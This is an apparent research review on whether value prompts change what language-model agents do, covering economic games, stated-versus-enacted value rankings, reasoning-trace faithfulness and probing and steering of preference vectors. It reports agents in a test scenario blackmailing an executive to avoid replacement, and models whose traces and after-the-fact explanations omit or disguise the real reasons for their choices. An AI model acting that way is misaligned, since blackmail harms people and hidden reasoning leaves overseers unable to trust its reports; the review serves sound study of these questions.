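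In the second experiment, the researchers gave four models an assigned value, picked at random from the four on offer. Every prompt named the value, defined it and gave examples. In the selection condition, the model had to choose the action that best reflects the value. In the adoption condition, it had to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. On average, the models chose the matching action in 88.7% of cases in the selection condition and slightly less often in the adoption condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance". They suggest that a model may be unwilling to act on a value even when it can identify the action that expresses it.

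But the persona determined most of the models' choices. A model that ignored the assigned value would choose the matching action in about 25% of cases, because the target was randomly one of four options. Since no model dropped by more than 3.9 points on average, the four models together must still have matched the value in at least about 85% of cases.

The small drop may also have causes other than resistance. In a sample of 50 questions, two experts with PhD-level training agreed with the labels only 91.3% of the time, which suggests that some labels are debatable. The model also answers a different question in each condition. Someone who strongly values achievement usually has other values too, and might not choose the action that expresses achievement most purely. An answer counted as an error could be a good prediction of what such a person would do.

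Huang and colleagues also looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in the selection condition, and found drops of up to 10% in the adoption condition. They use this to rule out the possibility that the model hadn't recognised the value. But choosing questions this way sets the selection score at 100%, so the adoption score can only be equal or lower. Small differences in wording would produce a drop even if the two conditions were equally difficult. A fair comparison would also count the questions that a model got wrong in the selection condition and right in the adoption condition.

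The high scores don't show that the models cared about the assigned values either, because the prompt defined the value just before the question and a model gave up nothing by choosing the matching action.

### Fairness against money

Economic games can make players choose between a value and money. In the dictator game, a player offers someone else a share of a pot. The player keeps the rest if the other person accepts and everything if the other person refuses, so a player interested only in money would offer nothing. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had openly available models play this game with imaginary money. By default, most of them offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

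To infer preferences from these offers, Cook and colleagues used a standard model of inequality aversion by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. It gives each offer the value

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money the player keeps, the second is a penalty for keeping more than the other person gets, and the third is a penalty for keeping less. As in the model of the catering agent's choice, a random component allows for inconsistency. While the offer is below half the pot, raising p by 0.1 costs the player 0.1 of the pot and reduces the penalty by 0.2α. The player therefore does best by sharing equally if α is greater than 0.5, and by offering nothing if it is smaller. Converted from logarithms, the estimates of α are about 1.5 for Phi 4, 3.7 for OLMo 2 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. In an analysis of earlier experiments with people,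 the estimate was about 0.42.

These figures describe default priorities in one version of the game, and other versions gave different results. When Cook and colleagues described the same payoffs as a currency trader's offer to an institutional buyer, most offers fell towards zero. The model's role also mattered. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended offering about 6% when it advised a player, but offered about 51% as the player. These changes aren't necessarily inconsistent, since many people would share a windfall with a stranger but not give a bank a discount. But some of the apparent fairness may also come from textbooks. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept such offers, although a refusal would have cost it nothing.

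The researchers then gave seven models 60 personas, fictional Americans with an age, a job, a home town and a short character sketch. The persona explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other six models. For example, when Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant, it appealed to her professional values but still offered 45%, close to an equal split. In the catering case, a similar agent would write a new memo but order the same platter.

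However, these personas are not value prompts. An accountant's profile does not imply that she would share less, so a model that leaves its offer unchanged may be portraying her faithfully. The percentages also measure only differences between personas, so they would not show an increase in generosity that was the same for all 60.

In a part of the study closer to value prompts, Cook and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity under contrasting descriptions, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". They then used a form of activation steering, turning the difference into a control vector and adding it to the model's activity while it played the ordinary dictator game. The vector moved offers towards zero in one direction and towards half in the other, although Gemma 3 became fairer only at extreme settings. The researchers had derived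 the vector from the currency version, so its effect wasn't limited to the wording of one game.

Two contrasting value prompts produce a difference inside the network that can change choices as well as explanations. The prompts alone might have a weaker effect than an amplified vector. The clearest evidence that prompts alone can change choices is still the travel experiment by Brazilek and colleagues, in which a company identity changed which tickets all ten models bought.

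### Training a value with questionnaire answers

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained models to change their values, without using value prompts, to test whether a change in self-reports carries over to other decisions. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values, for example that the speaker likes to aim high and works hard to succeed. They then trained three small models to rate the statements for one value at 1 out of 6, meaning that it hardly motivates them, and to rate all others as before. As a control, they trained a copy of each model in the same way on its original ratings.

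Ratings of new statements about the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for other values changed by 0.6 points or less. The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives security less weight should be more likely to blame the writer. The score is positive if probability moves towards the verdict that fits the weakened value and negative if it moves towards the opposite verdict. The average score over seven values was 5.1% for Falcon3, 10.6% for Llama 3.1 and 18.5% for Qwen3.

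Conformity was an exception, because the models rated it lower but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that three quarters of the conformity statements contained words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" or "respect", while statements for most other values more often used active words, such as "choose" and "pursue". They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements in active language and trained the models again. The scores for the effect on verdicts rose from −3.6%, −2.4% and −3.0% to 3.6%, 2.8% and 2.0%. When they made the wording of the self-direction, benevolence and universalism statements more restrained, the effect weakened in every model, and for universalism in Qwen3 it reversed, from 14.6% to −11.8%.

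These rewrites may have altered the values as well as the style. One statement changed from "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me" to a remark that clear personal goals are important for motivation, which leaves out setting one's own goals, a central part of self-direction. The results still give companies a reason to try active wording in value prompts. "You look for ways to spare animals" might influence a lunch order more than "You respect animals", although it is closer to an instruction. An experiment would have to compare the two wordings, because training a model on statements could have different effects from putting them in a prompt.

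Judging strangers is still a matter of giving opinions, so Nie and colleagues also tested the models' choices in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which a player chooses actions to collect points and complete achievements. All three models scored lower after being trained to care less about achievement. The lower scores could reflect less ambition or less skill. General tests of knowledge and arithmetic showed no severe loss of ability, but they don't measure skill at text adventures.

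A comparison with the models trained to put less weight on power helps separate the two explanations. Qwen3's score fell by 7.3 points when the training targeted achievement but rose by 6.6 when it targeted power, which is hard to explain by general damage from training. Llama 3.1 lost 3.1 points for achievement and 2.2 for power, and Falcon3 lost 9.6 and 5.2, so much of the drop in these models may be unrelated to achievement. Putting less weight on power could also affect the score directly, since influence may help a player win.

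### How the question changes the gap

Estimates of the gap between stated and enacted values also depend on which answers a test allows. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, measured models' default priorities among 16 values taken from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. To find a model's stated ranking, they asked it which of two values is more important. To find its enacted ranking, they used a method called LitmusValues, in which the model chooses between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has falsified its results, but exposing the fraud would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and the wins determine the ranking, as chess results determine player ratings.

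The stated and enacted rankings had a correlation of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For both models, privacy was 14th in the stated ranking and first in the enacted one. This looks like a wider gap than the one in VALACT-15K, where the correlation was positive. But both kinds of question forced the model to pick a side, with no option to answer that it had no preference or that the choice depended on the situation.

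In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 24 models, let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and left these neutral answers out of the rankings. When they allowed neutral answers only in the questions about stated values, the two rankings became much more similar. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

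So the same model can appear consistent or inconsistent, depending on the answer options. Neither result gives the true size of the gap. The high correlation reflects only the comparisons in which a model gave a definite answer. The low one is partly due to a lack of data, since many models gave too few decisive answers to the dilemmas to rank 16 values reliably. But an agent often has to decide. The catering agent must order something even if it has no firm preference, so forced choices may predict its orders better than a test that lets it abstain.

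Mahajan and colleagues then tested a value prompt by putting each model's stated ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt and giving it the dilemmas again. The choices of a few small models moved closer to their stated rankings, but those of many models, including every Claude model, moved further away. They conclude that telling a model its stated values is often not enough to override its existing tendencies. They also cite work by Liu and others in which system prompts improved agreement with a set of three values by about 23%, but with a set of six by only 4%.

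A ranking of 16 values is an unusually difficult value prompt, much harder to follow than one sentence about animals that a company adds. In each dilemma, the model has to work out which values are at stake, find them in the list and compare their positions. It also has to interpret the dilemma in the same way as the model that assigned values to the actions. The model could therefore fail because the ranking is hard to apply, even if it gives the ranking weight.

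In strategic games, a choice also depends on how far ahead an agent plans and what it expects others to do. An agent sharing a fish stock with others might take too many fish because it gives little weight to the environment, or because it doesn't consider next season. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both influences together. Its model has one set of parameters for the weight an agent gives to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Another set describes how the agent decides, including how strongly it discounts the future and how often it thinks only one step ahead, repeats its last action or chooses at random. This extends the distinction between a changed weight and more erratic choices to decisions made over several rounds.

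Abels and colleagues gave models persona prompts with 24 profiles of priorities and had them play three games about shared costs, collective risks and common resources. The models also completed 15 standard tests of economic preferences. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but a model fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. The researchers conclude that the games reveal something stable that the tests can miss.

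The priorities inferred from the games broadly matched those in the persona prompts, although the match varied between language models, games and kinds of priority. This supports the priority hypothesis more strongly than a shift in opinions does, because the personas' concerns competed with the agent's own payoff and the analysis accounted for poor planning. But it doesn't show whether the agent held these priorities itself or was only following the prompt.

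## Whether the value does any work in the reasoning

Many models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through a task before they answer or act. Suppose the catering agent's trace reads, "The cheaper menu uses eggs from caged hens, so I will order the other one." Although the value prompt seems to have worked, the agent could have chosen the more expensive menu because its caterer delivers faster. The model generates the trace just as it generates the memo, so the reason in the trace may not be the reason for the choice.

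A working value appears in the reasoning trace and determines the agent's action. If the value appears in the trace but something else, such as price, determines the action, the mention is decorative. An unmentioned value determines the action without appearing in the trace. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can delete the mention from the trace, or the value prompt from the instructions, and see whether the action changes.

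| Pattern | Does the trace mention animals? | Order without the mention | Order without the value prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working value | Yes | Changes | Changes |
| Decorative mention | Yes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Unmentioned value | No | No mention to delete | Changes |

Some agents will fall between these rows. The value prompt stays in the model's input while the model chooses, so it can affect the order directly as well as through the trace. If removing the mention from the trace leaves the order unchanged but removing the prompt changes it, the value affects the order, but not through the mention.

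### Shopping for a user with values

Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, compared what web-browsing agents wrote with what they clicked. They built six websites modelled on real ones, including Amazon and Yelp, and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight. The agents worked for Sarah, a fictional 30-year-old. In some runs, the prompt named and defined one of her broad values, such as universalism, frugality or tradition. In others, it named a concrete preference, such as vegan products, and in the baseline runs it named neither. Because the values were Sarah's, an agent that acted on them may only have been serving her well.

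The researchers split each of the 427 completed runs into pairs of consecutive actions, such as a search followed by a filter. They then scored how similar two runs were, from 0 for no pairs in common to 1 for the same pairs in the same proportions. The average was 0.17 for runs with the same value or preference and 0.08 for runs with different ones, so Sarah's values affected what the agents did as well as what they wrote. But both figures are low, and part of the difference may come from the preferences, which are close to direct orders because they often correspond to a particular filter.

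In some runs, the traces showed agents using the value to decide what to look for. One agent reasoned that Sarah, who values tradition, would like a family-owned or long-established café, and then searched the descriptions for signs of ownership. In other runs, the agent mentioned the value but followed a generic cue, which Gebreegziabher and colleagues call "rationalization". For example, one agent invoked universalism and then clicked on discounts. When Sarah valued frugality, agents picked the first headphones with a discount badge and called this frugal, although cheaper ones were on the same page.

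The agents also favoured low prices when the prompt gave no value. In these baseline runs, the headphones they chose were, on average, at about the 9th percentile of the price range. When an agent clicks on a discount and cites universalism as the reason, it may therefore be following its default preference for low prices. Discount and bestseller badges also shortened the agents' searches. With a value in the prompt, GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps in tasks with such badges and 5.9 in tasks without them.

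An agent's mention of the user's value is weak evidence that the value affected its reasoning, because the prompt told agents to report how they were thinking about the value when relevant. The researchers also identified rationalization by reading the traces, and did not test whether removing the value would change the click. They found that runs that matched the value were longer than runs that contradicted it, and suggest that deliberation may help. The paper gives 13% as the share of variation in length that the match accounts for, but the share is only about 3% when calculated from their test statistic.

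### Acknowledging a patient's values

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) measured separately how often models acknowledge a value and how much it changes their recommendations. The study gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 two medical cases, a patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Each case ended with either one of 12 statements by the patient, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preferences. This gave 104 trials. The values were the patient's, so again not the agent's own.

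Each model recommended a treatment, rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and indicated whether it had acknowledged the patient's values and whether they had influenced the recommendation. All four models reported acknowledging the values in every trial that contained any. To measure the effect on the recommendation, Basu divided the change in the rating by 4, the distance between the ends of the scale:

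sensitivity = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

The average change in ratings ranged from 0.13 of the maximum for Gemini to 0.27 for DeepSeek, or about half a point to one point on the scale. (The paper describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum shift, but its index gives 13% to 27%.) For eight of the statements, Basu had specified in advance which way the rating should move. DeepSeek's ratings always moved in that direction, and Gemini's did so 62.5% of the time. DeepSeek, whose ratings changed most, was the only model that sometimes reported no influence.

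A doctor can therefore learn almost nothing from the acknowledgement about whether the patient's values changed the advice. It is harder to say whether the advice changed too little. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same examination whatever she thinks of side effects. Claude and Gemini also had an average rating of 2 without a statement, so they could move only one point towards gentler treatment, but the index divides the change by four. The models rated their own recommendations, no clinician checked the ratings, and each combination ran only once.

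Basu also tried to strengthen the effect in GPT-5.2 on one of the cases. Asking the model to list the patient's values before reasoning lowered its sensitivity from 0.167 to 0.146, while asking it to score each treatment option on several criteria raised it to 0.229. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference is plausible because a model can list values without comparing any options.

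### Reasoning before giving advice

A model that reasons before it acts can apply its values to the case. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether such reasoning brings a model's advice closer to its stated default values. They collected 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance. For each one, a model stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of Schwartz's ten values. It then advised the person twice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. Another language model identified the values in the advice and whether the advice encouraged them.

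The table shows how well stated values matched the advice in 500 of the situations. A perfect match would score 1, and random labels scored about 0.3.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Reasoning reduced the match in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, the appearance of principled reasoning without the corresponding behaviour. In GPT-4o, values such as achievement, power and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security and universalism carried over into the advice more often.

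But a value can disappear from the advice because the model considered it and found something else more important. Someone giving advice about a risky job may consider how exciting it is and still recommend a safer one. Reasoning can also give a model good grounds to change a judgement it made without reasoning, which this test would count as a failure. The "actions" here are also advice, which another model had to interpret. The results show that more reasoning doesn't guarantee a closer match, but they don't show that the values in the traces had no effect on the advice.

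Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a mismatch between models' justifications and their choices. They gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas, without a value prompt. Language models then graded the answers using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the answers reached the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Asking the models to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

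Overall, the choices matched the justifications fairly well, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-minded reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues assigned to a lower stage. The gap between reasons and choices was smallest in two large models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

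Assigning a stage to a choice is questionable, because Kohlberg's theory classifies the reasons people give. A man who steals a drug for his dying wife could do so on principle or because he fears loneliness. So the mismatch may partly come from how the choices were graded. For value prompts, the more useful finding is that the justifications are so uniform. If a model appeals to dignity and rights in nearly every dilemma, we can't tell from this language what decided any one of them.

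### Editing the reasoning

A causal test intervenes in the trace. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes it formally for an agent that answers a query q after the reasoning steps s₁ to sₙ. The experimenter replaces step k with a contradictory step s′ₖ and lets the agent continue from there, so that it writes all later steps anew:

a* = f(q, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, s′ₖ, s*ₖ₊₁, …, s*ₙ)

If the new answer a* differs from the original one more often than chance would explain, the step mattered.

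In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through a maze. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers could interrupt the reasoning, make the model choose immediately, and read off the probability of each move.

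One experiment combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that went with the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of that reasoning was included. It gave the move it had originally made in that maze a probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

In another experiment, they added one sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning, saying that, after another look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. The table shows how often the model switched to that move, by the probability it had given its eventual move before the edit.

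| Probability of the eventual move | Switches after the added sentence |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered. This is good evidence that reasoning text can control an action, at least in one small model and one maze. By contrast, targeted edits to the network's internal activations had little effect.

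However, the added sentence named a move rather than a value, as if the catering agent had been told "The correct order is the humane menu". To test whether the agent uses the value, an experimenter should change a reason without naming a menu, for example by replacing "Animals matter more than a small surcharge" with "A small surcharge matters more than animals". If the agent then orders the cheaper menu, it has used the reason to choose.

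*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, comes closer to this. Models changed their choice of action in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases when given a human expert's reasoning trace that opposed it, and in 1.3% to 9.3% when the trace supported it. *MoReBench* concludes that reasoning traces are probably faithful in this setting, meaning they reflect what produced the answer. But the experiment shows only that models follow an argument someone else puts in their trace. Their own traces could still leave out the reasons for their choices.

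A high rate of switching may also be a sign of gullibility. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested this with 400 pairs of actions from a simulated household. When the researchers planted a plausible but incorrect reason for the worse action, the original model followed it in 81.75% of cases, and the model trained with their method followed it in 28.25%. The trained model still benefited from its own reasoning, since its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% when it had to choose without any.

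In some experiments, the content of the reason planted in a model's reasoning trace hardly matters. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, more than 99% of the lists included the expected item, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted a thought into the trace that the model must avoid Einstein, either because it hates humans or because political propaganda has misused his name. The two Qwen models then included the expected items in only 7% to 14% of their lists, whichever kind of reason they got. This suggests that the instruction to leave someone out caused most of the drop.

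### Deleting a stated motive

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested a motive that models had written down themselves. They used the blackmail scenario by Lynch and colleagues, in which an agent that faces replacement can threaten to expose an executive's affair. Models that choose blackmail often write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" in their reasoning traces. To find out whether these sentences matter, the researchers deleted them and had four models generate the rest of the trace again many times. Models often repeat a deleted idea later, so the researchers kept deleting it until it no longer reappeared.

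The self-preservation sentences disappeared easily, and removing them hardly changed the outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are more like an after-the-fact justification than a cause.

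This is strong evidence that mentioning self-preservation doesn't affect the choice in these traces. It is weaker evidence that self-preservation plays no part, because the threat of replacement is still in the prompt and could affect the choice even if those sentences don't. Testing that would require changing the scenario too.

The study also shows how an edit can fail. Handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail had little effect. Sentences that had the same meaning, but that the model could have written at that point, had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit. In the maze, by contrast, the model had to act immediately after the added sentence and couldn't correct it. A clumsy edit to the catering agent's trace that leaves the order unchanged therefore doesn't prove that the value played no part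 in the reasoning.

### Reasons the trace leaves out

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning traces can omit what drove an answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues edited traces that same year and found signs of unfaithfulness, especially in larger models. The models in both studies are now obsolete, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues replicated the finding about hints in models trained to reason.

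Other work in the review suggests that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to solve the task. The catering agent may need written steps for a complicated calculation, but probably not to choose between two menus. Its trace could therefore be less reliable about why it chose a menu than about how it added up the bill.

A model may also settle on an answer well before its reasoning ends. In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning trace. When the model explicitly stated a decision in the trace, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). A value that first appears in the trace after the preference has settled is unlikely to have decided the move.

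Training may explain why a model's reasoning trace can be invalid even when its answer is correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) says that developers reward reasoning models mainly for correct final answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, earned rewards for accuracy and format, with no direct assessment of its reasoning. This encourages traces that help produce correct answers, whether or not they are valid derivations.

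Macar and colleagues also studied how an unmentioned influence enters a trace. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. For 40 questions on which the remark had an effect, they picked a trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. As they copied more of this trace into a prompt without the remark, the model gave the suggested answer more often, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The remark also made the model write "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, 30% less often. They use the term "nudged reasoning" for cases where a hidden influence biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall.

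A value prompt could work in the same way. The catering agent might dwell on the humane caterer's punctuality and the other firm's late deliveries without mentioning hens. Its trace would look like an argument about delivery times, but the agent would have chosen those facts out of concern for animals. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives a similar example of a default bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applications that differed in the applicant's religion, it never cited religion, but it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in one case and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

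Asking the agent afterwards to explain its behaviour is not reliable. When Hao and colleagues asked their models why an item was missing from the list, the models rarely gave the planted reason if it was hatred of humans: 1% of the time for Qwen3-8B, 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 18% for Qwen3-235B. With more respectable reasons, the rates rose to 14%, 35% and 71%. When the models didn't give the planted reason, they offered explanations such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are probably somewhat too low, because many of its lists still included the item, so the question didn't apply. But the pattern suggests that a model is more likely to report a reason that sounds acceptable. An agent whose value prompt tells it to put profit before animals might therefore explain its orders less candidly than one told to care about them.

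Another test changes the case instead of the trace. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes a method that changes the factor described as decisive in a trace and checks whether the answer changes too. If the catering agent writes that it paid extra because of the hens, the experimenter can offer the same two menus with eggs from equally well-kept hens. An agent that still pays the surcharge probably had another reason. A company that cannot see or edit a closed model's raw trace can run the same test using the explanation in the memo.

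This only checks the reasons an agent gives. To find a value the agent leaves out, the experimenter has to vary facts the trace doesn't mention, such as the hens' welfare when the agent says it based an order on delivery times.

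## What changes inside the network

A reasoning trace can leave out the reason for an order, but the network still has to compute the order. Researchers can record this computation and check whether a value prompt changes it.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activation or hidden state. In Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model from Google, the list has 5,376 numbers. Each layer updates this list using attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token's list separately. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the final layer. Attention heads can carry information from a sentence about animals in the system prompt into the activations of every later token,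 including the names of the menus.

We can think of an activation as a point in a space with 5,376 dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, and a probe is a way to find them. Suppose an experimenter records a model's activations for a thousand menus and knows how humane each menu is. She then looks for the weights v and the constant b that make the score

score = v · x + b

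match the humaneness of each menu as closely as possible, where x is the activation. If the formula also works for new menus, the activations contain information about humaneness in a form that is easy to read.

However, the probe may be detecting something else that goes along with humaneness. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy but may only be recognising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks that can check for this. Researchers give each word a random label, and if a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it is probably memorising words.

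Even a probe that reads the right quantity doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, an experimenter has to intervene. In activation steering, she adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model is running:

x′ = x + c · n · v / ‖v‖

Here n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so c = 0.06 adds a vector 6% of that length. If adding it changes the model's choices, the direction can influence them. A researcher can also remove the part of the activation that lies along v. If this changes the choices, the model was relying on that direction.

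Information that a probe can read from a model's activations often fails tests of whether it affects behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into simpler features and compared those that a probe reads with those that most affect the model's true-or-false answers. Many of the features the probe relied on reflected the model's state without driving its behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examined whether Gemma distinguishes settled gains and losses from those that exist only on paper, a difference that affects how much risk people take. A probe could read the distinction, even with new prompts, but shifting activations along the probe's direction didn't reliably change the model's risk-taking.

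### From task choices to a preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied these methods to models' preferences. They first studied the models' default values, using no persona prompt. They repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks and had the model choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included competition mathematics, everyday chatbot requests, and harmful requests, such as asking how to bribe officials.

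From these choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks it. They used a Thurstonian model, which has the same purpose as the logit model of the catering choice. It treats the appeal of each task as a random quantity with mean μ and spread σ, and the probability of choosing task i over task j is

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

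where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two tasks have the same mean, the model is equally likely to choose either.

They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of the user's message, before the model had written anything. They call the probe's weights, v, the preference vector. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

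A probe could predict the utilities well just by recognising the kind of task, since harmful requests have low utility for Gemma and the topic of a request is easy to detect. As a baseline, the researchers trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate network that represents the content of text as numbers. This probe predicted the utilities less accurately than the first. The preference vector also distinguished true statements from false ones, although it had been trained only on choices between tasks.

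### How the score changes with the prompt

If the vector represents what the model favours, a task's score should change when a prompt changes the model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested this with a persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive work disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a prewritten response that fulfilled each request, and read the probe's score at the end of the response. The table shows Gemma's average score for harmful tasks minus its average for harmless ones.

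| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Trained on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones with the default persona, and the evil persona reversed this order. The text encoder still scored harmless tasks higher, even though it processed the same conversations, including the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the evil persona and the default assistant use the same direction to represent the tasks each favours.

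The baseline explains part of the change, though, because its difference also shrank by about two thirds. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks narrowed but didn't reverse.

Other prompts in the study are closer to an ordinary value prompt. The researchers told the models "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", and did the same with other subjects. They measured how much each prompt changed the models' choices and the probe's scores. For tasks on the subject of the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95 in both models. Both cheese prompts mention cheese but move the scores in opposite directions, so the mention alone can't explain the correlation.

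The correlation remained high when the prompt and the task were less closely matched. In one test, the prompt expressed a love of cheese and a dislike of mathematics, or the reverse, and the task could be a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation was 0.88. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from a fascination with talks on AI to boredom with them. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the changed sentence showed the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

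A sentence about what a model likes can therefore change a measure of preference inside the network, and that change predicts how the model's choices will change. For the catering agent, we would expect "You care about animals" to raise the scores of humane menus. But the model didn't have to give up anything else to get the task it preferred, so we can't infer from these experiments how large a surcharge the agent would accept.

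### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector can affect choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. At the strongest setting, 6% of the typical activation length, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect. They picked this range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

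Steering also worked with all six persona prompts in this part of the study. On average, the share of choices for the steered task rose from about 5% to 95%. Cook and colleagues had also changed choices by steering, but with a vector derived from contrasting role descriptions. Gilg and colleagues derived theirs from the default assistant's choices, and steering with it still controlled the choices of the mathematician, slacker and sadist personas.

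Although the preference vector can be used to change Gemma's choices, Gemma doesn't seem to need it to choose. Removing its direction left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation is spread over many directions, so the model can do without any one of them. They also consider whether a single direction out of 5,376 is too small to matter, but removing random directions changed 4% to 25% of choices, which makes that explanation less convincing.

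Steering hardly worked in Qwen. It changed the share of choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though the probe was more accurate in Qwen. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer with a single vector. The claim that the preference vector controls choices therefore depends on results from one model.

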